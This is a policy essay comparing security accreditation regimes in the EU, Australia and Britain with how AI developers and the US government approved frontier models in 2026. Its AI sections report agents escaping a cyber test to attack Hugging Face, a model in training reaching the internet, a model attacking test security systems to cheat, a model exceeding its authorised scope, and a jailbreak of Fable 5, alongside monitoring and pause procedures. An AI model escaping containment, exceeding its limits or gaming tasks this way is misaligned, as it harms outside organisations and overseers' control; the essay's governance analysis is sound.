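The best example of a delay is the encrypted service, which needed the board's approval before it could formally begin. In 2023 the board's auditors made major findings about the connection between Galileo and the service's users, the programme's overall cyber security, and its ability to carry out the EU's emergency procedures. EUSPA reported that the audits were still open at the end of 2024 because the board was waiting for the programme to deal with the findings. It is unclear from the report whether the service would otherwise have been ready, so the board may not have been the only cause of the delay.

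OPM's inspector general could only recommend a shutdown, but Galileo's managers could not declare the new service open without the board.

The board has usually attached conditions when approving parts of Galileo already in use. In 2024 it found that the centre that watches Galileo for attacks needed better cyber monitoring. The Commission responded with an action plan for ESA and EUSPA. The board kept Galileo's existing services authorised and approved a major system update in conjunction with that plan. Switching off a navigation signal used by billions of devices would do immediate harm, so the board faces much the same difficulty as FedRAMP did with GCC High.

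The board has also shown some flexibility. Europe had no suitable heavy rocket available in 2024, so Galileo satellites had to launch from Cape Canaveral in Florida. The board approved two launches after the programme adapted its security procedures and used a security agreement between the EU and the United States. An approver concerned only with secrecy might have insisted on waiting for a European rocket.

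These accounts come from the board's chair and the agency that houses it, so they probably show the board at its best. The chair does complain in the yearly report that the programme's accreditation schedules were still missing or incomplete, which slows the board's work. Some delays that look like the board's fault may therefore begin with managers who don't tell it what they will need approved and when.

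### The Commission's plan to set a deadline

In April 2026 the European Commission proposed a new law for the agency, which would apply from 2028 if Parliament and the Council adopt it. The *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) keeps the sentence about strict independence but changes several of the rules that support it.

The most important change is that the Commission could, in "duly justified cases", ask the board to decide within three months. If the board did not decide in time, the law would treat the system as approved.

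This would change which side needs a majority. Suppose 14 countries want to approve a new service and 13 do not. Today the service stays closed, because approval needs at least 15 countries. Under the proposal, a refusal would presumably be a decision as well, so the 13 opponents would lack the qualified majority needed to stop the service, and it would open after three months. The deadline would also make it risky for the board to wait for repairs, as it did with the encrypted service. Unless the board assembled a majority for refusal in time, the service would open with the findings unresolved.

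Other changes would give the Commission more influence over the discussion:

- The member states could meet without the Commission only if it agreed in writing, and they would have to give it the documents from the meeting.
- The board could not make decisions about its money or staff without the Commission's favourable vote.
- The board could base its decisions only on information that the Commission had seen and had a chance to comment on.
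- Accreditation must not "unduly delay or prejudice" the programme.

The proposal is also vague about what happens when the Commission objects to a board decision because of cost or delay. Parliament and the Council would have a month to give their views, after which "the Commission or the Security Accreditation Board, as relevant" would take adequate measures. The wording does not explicitly let the Commission reverse the board, but a future Commission might argue that it allows this.

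There are reasonable arguments for some of this. The EU plans a large constellation of communications satellites, and the proposal would let the board approve the launches together instead of one by one. A deadline would also make the board accountable for delay, as Carroll wanted the Pentagon's approvers to be. Gessant reports in *European Commission satisfied with EU space programme* that the Commission had already wanted an "advisory board", apparently this one, to consider the programme's needs earlier in its decisions.

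The European Commission could have set a deadline without treating the board's silence as approval. It could have required a late board to explain the delay to Parliament, much as the Pentagon's approvers now have to give written reasons. The Commission did not carry out a full impact assessment, partly because, it said, the proposal reproduces the current legal basis. But the 2021 regulation contains no automatic approval, and the proposal gives no figures on how often the board has been late.

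### Australia's line at top secret

In Australia, who approves a system depends on how secret its information is. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) is the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, roughly the equivalent of the NSA. Its *Information security manual* (2026) draws on NIST's framework and follows much the same steps.

The manual assigns the work as follows:

| Information on the system | Who tests it | Who approves it |
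|---|---|---|
| Non-classified, Official: Sensitive, Protected or Secret | The organisation's own assessors, or outside assessors registered with a government scheme | The organisation's chief information security officer, or a delegate |
| Top Secret, including compartmented intelligence | ASD's assessors, or their delegates | The Director-General of ASD, or a delegate |

An organisation with no chief information security officer can have another senior executive approve its systems. When a company provides the service, the chief information security officer of the organisation that uses it makes the decision. If a system belongs to several organisations, several approvers can decide together.

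Approvers at every level can refuse to approve a system, limit what it does, set an expiry date for its approval or withdraw the approval later. They also approve the choice of safeguards at the start, so an owner learns early what the approver wants. The military approvers in Carroll's study often failed to give this early guidance. An organisation is legally bound to follow the manual only if a law or an official direction requires it.

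Until December 2024, a single instruction required owners to get authorization for each system from its authorising officer. ASD split the instruction in two that month to clarify that only its Director-General or a delegate could accept the risk of a top-secret system, according to ismcontrol.pages.dev, an unofficial copy of the manual's controls with their history. A separate control, *ISM-1967*, reproduced on the same site, requires ASD's assessors or their delegates to test these systems.

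### Why the decision should move outward as the stakes rise

An organisation that runs a system has good reason to be careful when a leak would mostly harm itself. But top-secret information often comes from other agencies or from allies, and a leak could expose their sources. In those cases, the organisation running the system bears only a small part of the loss.

In the earlier invented example, the highest risk worth accepting was 2%, but an owner who bore 20% of the loss would accept up to 10%. If the information belonged mostly to other people and the owner bore only 5% of the loss, the owner would accept up to 40%. The owner's judgement gets worse as more of the harm falls on others, so the case for an outside approver gets stronger.

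An outside approver is also more practical when there are few systems to approve. ASD could not examine every government website, but it may be able to keep enough specialists for top-secret computers. For more sensitive data, the US Army mostly raised the approver's rank, whereas Australia assigns approval to a different organisation, which works better when the generals also want the system.

One weakness of the rule is that a system's secrecy level reflects only the harm from a leak. A system that pays pensions to millions of people might hold nothing above Protected, so its own organisation could test and approve it, even though a week without payments would hurt far more people than the loss of many top-secret documents. The American impact rating is better in this respect because it covers more than leaks, but the United States does not use it to move the decision to another body.

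The change at top secret is also abrupt. An organisation can have its own staff test a Secret system and its own security chief approve it, but one level higher it controls neither job. This gives somebody in a hurry a reason to keep top-secret data off a new system, which would be harmless or even useful, or to argue that the data is not really top secret, which would defeat the rule.

The manual does not say who may be the Director-General's delegate. If the Director-General lets a senior official in the defence department approve that department's systems, the decision moves back towards the people who want them. ASD presumably also runs top-secret systems of its own, and its own head approves those. Ware's 1970 plan to use the NSA as an outside certifier had the same gap. The manual also gives no figures on how long ASD takes or how often it refuses, so it is hard to say how well the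 rule works.

### Britain's accreditors and Secure by Design

For many years British departments used accreditors, security specialists who judged a system's risks and accredited it on behalf of the department's leaders. An accreditor usually worked in the same department as the project but not for the project's manager, an arrangement similar to Australia's current rule for systems below top secret. The security branch of the intelligence agency GCHQ also supplied accreditors for services shared by many departments.

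Before launch, the project team wrote a long set of documents for the accreditor to review, covering the system's risks and safeguards. Critics complained that the review came too late, when changing the design would be expensive. They also thought that teams wrote the documents to satisfy the accreditor and then forgot about them, and that the approval soon went out of date. The project's leaders could treat security as the accreditor's responsibility, since the accreditor had signed the approval.

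Only the last complaint results from having a separate approver, whose signature gives the project's leaders somebody else to blame. An accreditor who joined the project at the start could have prevented late surprises, and one who received regular test results could have kept the approval up to date.

Britain's Ministry of Defence began replacing accreditation with Secure by Design in 2023, and the rest of central government adopted its own version. The team that delivers a service has to consider likely attacks from the start, build in protection and keep checking it for as long as the service runs. The team and its senior responsible owner, the official who answers for the project's success, own the risk. Security specialists still advise the team, but it no longer needs an accreditor's approval.

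This goes further than the American rules, which stop the manager who builds a system from authorizing it. The senior responsible owner has the money for repairs and can change a design while changes are still cheap. They have also promised to deliver the project, usually by a certain date, and take much of the credit if it succeeds. The owner in the invented example is in much the same position.

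Secure by Design could still produce safer systems than accreditation did, because if teams prevent weaknesses early, the owner will have fewer bad decisions to make at the end. But even if a team does the early work badly, the service can open without the agreement of anyone outside the project.

### Outside assessors under GovAssure

As departments gave up accreditation, the government made the testing of their most important systems more independent. In April 2023 the Cabinet Office, which coordinates British departments, launched GovAssure. A department identifies its critical systems and rates them against a framework from the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ. Outside assessors then check the ratings, and the department gets a plan for improvement. Before this, the government had relied largely on what departments reported about themselves.

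The first results were poor. The National Audit Office (2025), which audits the British government for Parliament, reported in *Government cyber resilience* that outside assessors had examined 58 critical departmental systems and found significant gaps. Across departments, several basic safeguards were weak, including keeping track of equipment, watching for attacks and planning how to respond to them. Departments also had at least 228 old "legacy" systems in March 2024, and the government did not know how vulnerable these were to attack.

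The auditors found that one in three cyber security posts in government was vacant or filled by temporary staff in 2023–24. They also concluded that the government would miss its target of making its critical functions much harder to attack by 2025.

These findings are weak evidence against Secure by Design, because most of the 58 systems were probably older than the policy and the results reflect more of the years when accreditors were still at work. They do not prove that accreditation failed either, because many systems will have changed since they were accredited, and there is no comparable group of systems that never had an accreditor.

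The findings are better evidence for outside testing. Departments had always been responsible for these systems, but the government learned how weak the systems were only after someone else checked. This is consistent with the back-checks in Gujarat.

The shortage of security staff makes it harder both for delivery teams to manage their own risk and for government to run an accreditation system. A team without a security specialist can hardly manage its risk, even if the policy clearly makes it responsible. But the government would also have struggled to hire enough good accreditors, and a queue for their approval would have delayed safe services as well as dangerous ones. A small team of outside assessors can at least concentrate on the most important systems.

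GovAssure's assessors cannot refuse a system, and most of the systems they examine are already running. A department with a bad report can keep its system open while it works through the improvement plan. The officials who decide how quickly to make the repairs are often the ones who have to keep the service running and pay for the work.

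## AI systems approved by those who build or deploy them

Apart from the federal review of models that the United States introduced in 2026, the company that develops an advanced AI model decides for itself whether to release it, much like a British project team under Secure by Design. If a federal agency then wants to use AI, its own staff decide whether it can.

### How OpenAI decides

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, bases its release decisions on what a model could help someone do, or could do by itself. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three dangerous abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. The framework addresses only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

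Each ability has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High in cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development.

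OpenAI's staff first test the model and write a report on its capabilities. They test a version that rarely refuses dangerous requests, because an attacker might get around the refusals. A second report describes how the model could cause severe harm, how well the safeguards work and what risk remains. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across OpenAI, reads both reports and can recommend release, more tests or stronger safeguards. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then makes the decision and accepts the residual risk.

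The jobs compare with those for a federal database as follows:

| Job | Federal database | OpenAI model |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | An assessor chosen by the authorizing official | OpenAI's staff, plus outside testers when OpenAI thinks the model warrants it |
| Advice | The agency's security staff | Safety Advisory Group |
| Accepting the residual risk | Authorizing official, who cannot be the system owner | Chief executive or a designee |
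| Overruling the decision | Usually the agency head | Board of directors |

The advisory group has little independence from the person it advises. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, chooses its chair and can make decisions without it. The chief executive can pay for better safeguards, a power Howard wanted approvers to have, but is also responsible for the company's revenue and competitive position.

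OpenAI's board is the main internal check. Its Safety and Security Committee can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved, according to OpenAI (2025), and the company's framework lets the board reverse management's decisions. When OpenAI restructured as a public benefit corporation, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained a promise that directors would consider only the company's mission in safety decisions. Directors may not weigh shareholders' financial interests in those decisions, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026).

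On paper, that gives the directors better incentives than the chief executive has. But the framework lets OpenAI release a model without the board's approval unless the board steps in, whereas Galileo's new encrypted service could not begin until its accreditation board agreed. The directors also depend on management for much of their information.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet Californian and European legal requirements. Its threshold for serious risk is much lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1bn of damage from one incident. OpenAI also has to write down why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable changes could make that justification fail. This requirement resembles the conditions on a federal authorization. However, the document refers readers back to the 2025 framework for who decides whether to release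 a model.

The people who prepare the evidence may have changed since then. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary of news coverage, reports that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team in August and gave its duties to other groups. Specialists spread across product and research teams may find it harder to object to a release, though the move won't necessarily make their work worse.

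### Releasing GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) dates the finding to the previous night. Under the company's 2025 framework, OpenAI should halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, but the framework contains no such standard. OpenAI had expected to update it before any of its models reached the Critical level.

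According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company still had a significant number of Astra tasks on hold on 18 August, while others continued because they met new security requirements. OpenAI could argue that those requirements were the missing standard. It also said it would revise the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was under way.

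On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, its first model at that level, and in the same announcement judged the safeguards sufficient for release. In the 25 days since the first warning, the company had written new requirements, built the safeguards and tested them.

The evidence of danger was strong. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them to run commands on the host computer. It also found a way to give an ordinary user's account full control of a hardened operating system. In another test, it found and used two unknown flaws that the testers had not planted.

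OpenAI offered two main kinds of evidence that it could release the model anyway. In tests designed to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got past the model's refusals, and OpenAI relies on separate filters and account monitoring to catch those.

The other evidence came from a test of whether the models would launch attacks that nobody had asked for. OpenAI gave them very hard cyber tasks in a simulated setting where they could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. This is a large improvement, but OpenAI designed the test after an incident it already understood, so Astra might still misbehave in a situation the designers did not think of.

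OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later but restricted its most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. It planned to extend access to more people who defend computer systems. The public version has monitors that can stop a task if the model seems to be exceeding its instructions. OpenAI warned that these monitors would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

These restrictions are a sensible compromise, because the skill that lets a criminal break into a hospital's computers also lets the hospital find the flaw first. A separate approver might have accepted them too, but would probably have set the standard before seeing whether Astra could meet it. *Path to Astra* does not name the person who accepted the risk or report what the advisory group recommended, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether anyone inside OpenAI disagreed.

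### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

The company, however, shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October, after internal tests showed that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Reuters reported this on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal.

This is good evidence that a developer can refuse to approve its own product. OpenAI gave up a planned launch because its own staff had found a fault that most customers could not have found beforehand. In the earlier invented example, by contrast, the owner approved a system with a 5% risk of a breach because other people would bear most of the loss.

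But the circumstances made refusal easier than usual. OpenAI's models had caused a widely reported intrusion that summer, so another incident would have harmed the company more than usual. And GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, so OpenAI lost only the extra revenue from an improved version. The same decision would be harder for a company that had no recent scandal and whose main product had fallen behind a competitor's. Two decisions a few weeks apart can't show how OpenAI would behave in that position.

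### Anthropic and the promise to pause

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a similar internal procedure in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. In the version in force in 2025, the chief executive and a senior employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer judged whether a model had reached a dangerous capability and whether the safeguards were adequate. Before releasing it, they had to tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of Anthropic's directors, but they did not need the approval of either.

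In its older policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise in a rewritten policy that took effect on 24 February 2026 and was built around published safety plans and risk reports. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

The argument for the change is that a pause by one company may achieve little if its competitors carry on. The world would get a model with the same dangers a few months later, perhaps from a less careful developer. But every developer can reason this way, and if they all do, nobody pauses. The change also makes Anthropic's decision to stop depend partly on how far ahead it is, which has nothing to do with how dangerous the model is.

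OpenAI's framework has a narrower exception. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. It has to confirm the facts, announce the change, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. A federal official has no such exception, so OPM could not have defended its lapsed authorizations by showing that another agency's were worse.

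Anthropic can still choose to pause, but its employees and critics can no longer hold it to a public promise to do so when a pause would be expensive. The decision now depends more on the judgement of the executives at the time.

### Approval before testing and internal use

Several models caused harm in 2026 before anyone had approved them for release. In July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, and OpenAI learned of it only from Hugging Face. Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reported that California sued in November and that its attorney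 general called the attack one of 80 known incidents.

No court has ruled on these claims. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI laboratory had found, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). Other laboratories have had incidents. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. A Meta model still in development hacked an outside system because an independent testing company had set up the test wrongly, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report reproduced by the Office of Rep. Lieu.

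Testers could safely examine the benefits database before it opened, but testing a model that can attack computers is itself dangerous, especially because testers remove some of its safeguards to see what it can do. The Meta case shows that hiring an outside tester does not remove this danger. Somebody has to approve the test as well as the release, and check the tester's own systems.

OpenAI's 2025 framework required a model at the High cyber level to have safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale use inside the company. But until the July attack, OpenAI did not monitor every training run or test in which a model could use tools. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, which can teach it to cheat if the reward is badly designed.

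OpenAI now monitors all such training and testing for its stronger models. It aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system detecting something worrying. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, which gives a developer in a hurry a reason to cut it back.

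These measures did not prevent another escape. On 20 September a model in training exploited a mistake in the network settings to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of the company's November account.

Eight days after the escape, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company, which was still writing the rules, wants these documents eventually to become "safety cases", the detailed arguments that aviation and nuclear companies make to show that a system is safe. By November it also required a safety review before a model moved from research to use by staff, and another before public release.

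Internal use deserves its own approval because staff can connect a model to the internet, the company's code and its messaging system. The model is then operating on real systems before any public release. An outside approver who examined only the finished product would miss this stage, but one who had to approve every training run would need to understand much unfinished research and could delay harmless work.

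### How federal agencies approve their own use of AI

When a federal agency uses AI to help decide who gets a benefit, a mistake can leave someone without money even if the software is secure. In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) addressed such risks in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, which replaced a memo from the previous year. M-25-21 did not cover national security systems.

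M-25-21 placed the strictest requirements on "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or other significant effect on, for example, people's civil rights, access to government services, health or safety. Suppose the benefits agency buys a model to read claims and flag likely fraud. That use is high-impact if caseworkers stop payments largely because of the flag, but using the same model to draft internal emails normally is not.

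Before starting a high-impact use, the agency had to test the model under conditions that reflected the real work. It might run the fraud model on old claims whose outcomes it knew. An agency that could not see the vendor's code or data could give the model inputs and study the outputs. The agency also had to write an impact assessment covering the purpose, the quality of the data, the likely effects on the public and the costs.

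Someone in the agency who had not helped develop the system then had to review the assessment, and an official had to accept the risk. The reviewer was independent of the project but not of the agency. Both the reviewer and the official would work for the agency head, who might have promised Congress that the fraud model would save money.

The agency's chief AI officer could waive a requirement for a particular use, but had to find in writing that meeting it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably obstruct critical operations. The officer also had to report the waiver to OMB. OMB told chief AI officers to promote the use of AI in their agencies as well, so the person who granted exceptions had a professional interest in seeing the projects go ahead. Small pilot projects could also proceed without all the safeguards, under the officer's supervision.

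Unlike an ordinary authorization to operate, M-25-21 required agencies to give people affected by a high-impact decision a way to appeal it, where appropriate. Agencies also had to keep monitoring the system after launch. A claimant wrongly flagged for fraud could report the mistake to the agency, but the people in the benefits database could hardly report unencrypted backups, because they would not know the backups existed.

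### Where the comparison with a database breaks down

OpenAI and the agencies both separate testing from the approval decision, at least on paper, and require someone to accept the remaining risk. The federal practice of approving a system for a stated purpose and setting is harder to apply to a model. An official approving the benefits database knows who will use it and what it holds, but OpenAI cannot list everything millions of people will ask Astra to do. It therefore assesses what the most malicious users could achieve, then limits who can use the most dangerous functions.

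The agency can examine the fraud task closely but knows little about how the model was built. Its approval and the developer's so cover different risks, and neither approver can check the other's work. In November OpenAI gave four outside evaluators access to its laboratories, which may eventually give agencies more to rely on.

Developers also keep changing their models. Under its 2026 governance framework, OpenAI considers every six months whether to update its safety report on each of its most capable models, and may leave the report unchanged if the model's capabilities have not materially changed. A change that looks trivial to the developer could matter a lot to the benefits agency, for instance if the fraud model became slightly worse at reading claims written in Spanish. The agency would have to repeat its own tests after each model update to detect such a change.

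A developer's incentives also differ from an agency's. In the earlier invented example, the highest risk worth accepting was 2%. Suppose a developer gets 20% of a model's benefit, because customers get the rest, but would bear only 2% of the loss from a disaster. It would accept a risk of up to 20% (2% × 0.2 ÷ 0.02), ten times that limit. Lawsuits like California's could raise the developer's share of the loss, but no company could pay for the largest harms in OpenAI's framework.

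Finally, an agency that regrets approving a database can switch it off. A developer can do the same with a model that runs only on its own computers. But if the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, other people can keep copies and remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot withdraw those copies.

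## The 2026 US federal review of AI models before release

In June 2026 President Trump issued an order asking American developers to let federal agencies examine their most capable models before release. The order gave no agency the power to refuse a model. Ten days later the Commerce Department used a separate legal power against Anthropic, and the company switched off its two newest models for every customer.

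### From the Mythos preview to the June order

In April, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Anthropic kept the model from the public and gave it to about 50 organisations.

The administration had spent its first year dismantling the previous government's AI safety rules, but it now began to consider reviewing AI models before release. On 4 May the New York Times reported that the NSA, the director of national intelligence and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director might oversee the reviews. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, noted that a review would not necessarily stop a release. The next day the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing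 body in the Commerce Department, announced expanded testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

An early draft of the order would reportedly have made the review mandatory. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026) reports that Trump called off a signing on 21 May because he did not want to get in the way of America's lead. On 2 June he signed a revised version that cut the government's access from 90 days to 30. *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (Mondaq, 2026) describes the cut as a compromise between officials worried about national security and those opposed to regulation.

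### What Executive Order 14409 requires

Most of the order's requirements fall on the government. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), set a sixty-day deadline for a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for reviewing the strongest models. The Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) had to produce both. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", after consulting CISA and White House officials.

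Suppose a developer is finishing a model that is very good at finding software flaws. Under the framework, the developer can:

1. ask the government whether the model is covered
2. give federal agencies access to it for up to thirty days before sending it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure
3. choose those partners together with the government.

The agencies have at most thirty days before the model is released to partners. That release may come well before the public gets the model.

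The government does not approve or reject a model's release. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model. A developer can stay out of the framework, or take part and then release the model without fixing the problems the agencies found. The test covers only cyber capabilities, so an ability to help people make biological weapons would not bring a model within its scope.

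The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to join, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. It also notes that the order relies on existing funds, and that federal systems holding sensitive details of many models could attract attackers.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

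Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and was released for general use, while Mythos has fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted organisations for defensive work.

At 5:21pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

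The letter imposed an export control, a power separate from the executive order. Export controls let the government require a licence before a company gives sensitive technology to foreigners. The relevant section of the June order says only that it does not itself create a licensing requirement, and the order leaves agencies' existing legal powers unchanged. The letter therefore did not breach the order, but for nineteen days it had much the same effect as the licensing requirement that the order disclaimed. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, called the letter an escalation in the use of these controls.

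The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got round Fable's safeguards by wording their requests in a particular way. The model then identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several less capable models found the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration code.

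If that is right, the bypass gave attackers nothing new. But Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion, and the government has not published its own evidence. Officials also had reason to worry about even a small bypass, because Fable and Mythos share a model, and someone who got past all of Fable's safeguards would have Mythos's ability to attack computers. A short suspension while experts checked would have been a defensible precaution.

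However, an export control was poorly suited to this purpose. Its terms would have let an American criminal keep using Fable but barred Anthropic's own foreign engineers from it. The letter cut off everyone's access only because Anthropic could not tell American users from foreign ones.

The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable the next day. It had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless programming work more often. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. Although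 the government had just denied creating an approval requirement, he said in a public post that officials had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to measure how serious a bypass was. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, has since drafted a scale that rates a bypass from zero to three on how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the first criterion matters most. On Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score zero on that criterion. A shared scale could shorten the next dispute, but companies wrote this one,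 and the government has no duty to follow it.

### The restricted release of GPT-5.6

While Fable was still unavailable, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), published on 26 June, says the company restricted the model to a small group of partners at the government's request and told the government who they were. Raj's *White House asks OpenAI to limit early release of GPT 5.6* (2026) cites an Axios report that the request came from the National Cyber Director's office and the White House science office. The newsletter article *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that around 20 organisations were approved.

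The administration reportedly approved customers one by one, under criteria it did not publish. Officials wanted intelligence agencies to have time to identify threats before hostile governments could use the model, Kundu (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*. Giving defenders a head start is sensible, and OpenAI did something similar voluntarily when it restricted Astra's cyber functions in September. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accepted the case for testing but said he did not like "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*.

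No known legal order forced OpenAI to agree. The framework did not exist yet, and the company judged that GPT-5.6 was below its own Critical threshold for cyber capabilities. But the government had just shown that it could force a competitor's model offline in an evening. OpenAI had also filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and a fight with the government could have frightened investors. OpenAI called the limited release "the strongest path to broader availability" and said the process should not become the long-term default. The restriction lasted about two weeks.

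### Testing a model and stopping it

Five parts of the American and British governments had some role in these releases, and only one had the power to stop a model:

| Body | Role in 2026 | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Tests models under voluntary agreements with developers | None |
| UK AI Security Institute | Tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch | None |
| Director of the NSA | Decides which models are covered | None under the order |
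| White House cyber and science offices | Asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 | Persuasion |
| Commerce Department | Ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users | Export controls |

CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute, a research body inside a British government department, act as assessors. They try to get a model to give dangerous help, report their findings to the developer, and may persuade it to strengthen a safeguard. The developer then decides whether to release the model.

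Unlike an assessor's report on a federal database, Fable's test results did not go to an official who had to approve or refuse the system. Anthropic says that its own staff, the US government, the British institute and private firms spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards before launch, and that none of them found a method that would unlock a wide range of cyber capabilities. Three days later, these results did not prevent the Commerce Department from acting on a report from Amazon. Bad results would have kept the model off the market only if Anthropic or the department had chosen to act on them.

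The Commerce Department officials who sent the letter could have consulted experts at CAISI, which is part of the department, but it is unclear whether they did so before sending it. CAISI's researchers later tested both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extremely strong. A rule requiring the department to obtain CAISI's findings before suspending a model, or within a few days afterward in an emergency, would have connected the tests to the decision.

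Testers without power also depend on developers' goodwill. A developer can end a voluntary agreement, so CAISI has a reason to avoid displeasing developers. Hatheway notes that CAISI describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in government, which is an unlikely description for an inspector.

### Independence from the companies

Unlike auditors under Gujarat's old system, the federal reviewers do not depend on fees from the companies they examine. But developers choose whether to submit a model, and Hatheway points out that most people able to evaluate frontier models work for the companies that build them.

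After the Fable dispute, Anthropic promised to give government evaluators significant computing power and to send technical staff to work alongside them. This will probably improve the tests, because an outsider can waste weeks learning how to run an unfamiliar model. But it also puts the developer's engineers beside the people meant to catch the developer's mistakes. The evaluators' independence would be safer if they had their own computers and a private way to discuss results.

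The companies helped write the rules too. The order told agencies to design the framework with developers, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft, according to tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian summary of Axios's reporting. Developers know which demands are practical, so it made sense to consult them. But university researchers and the companies' customers had no comparable public opportunity to comment.

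### Independence from the White House

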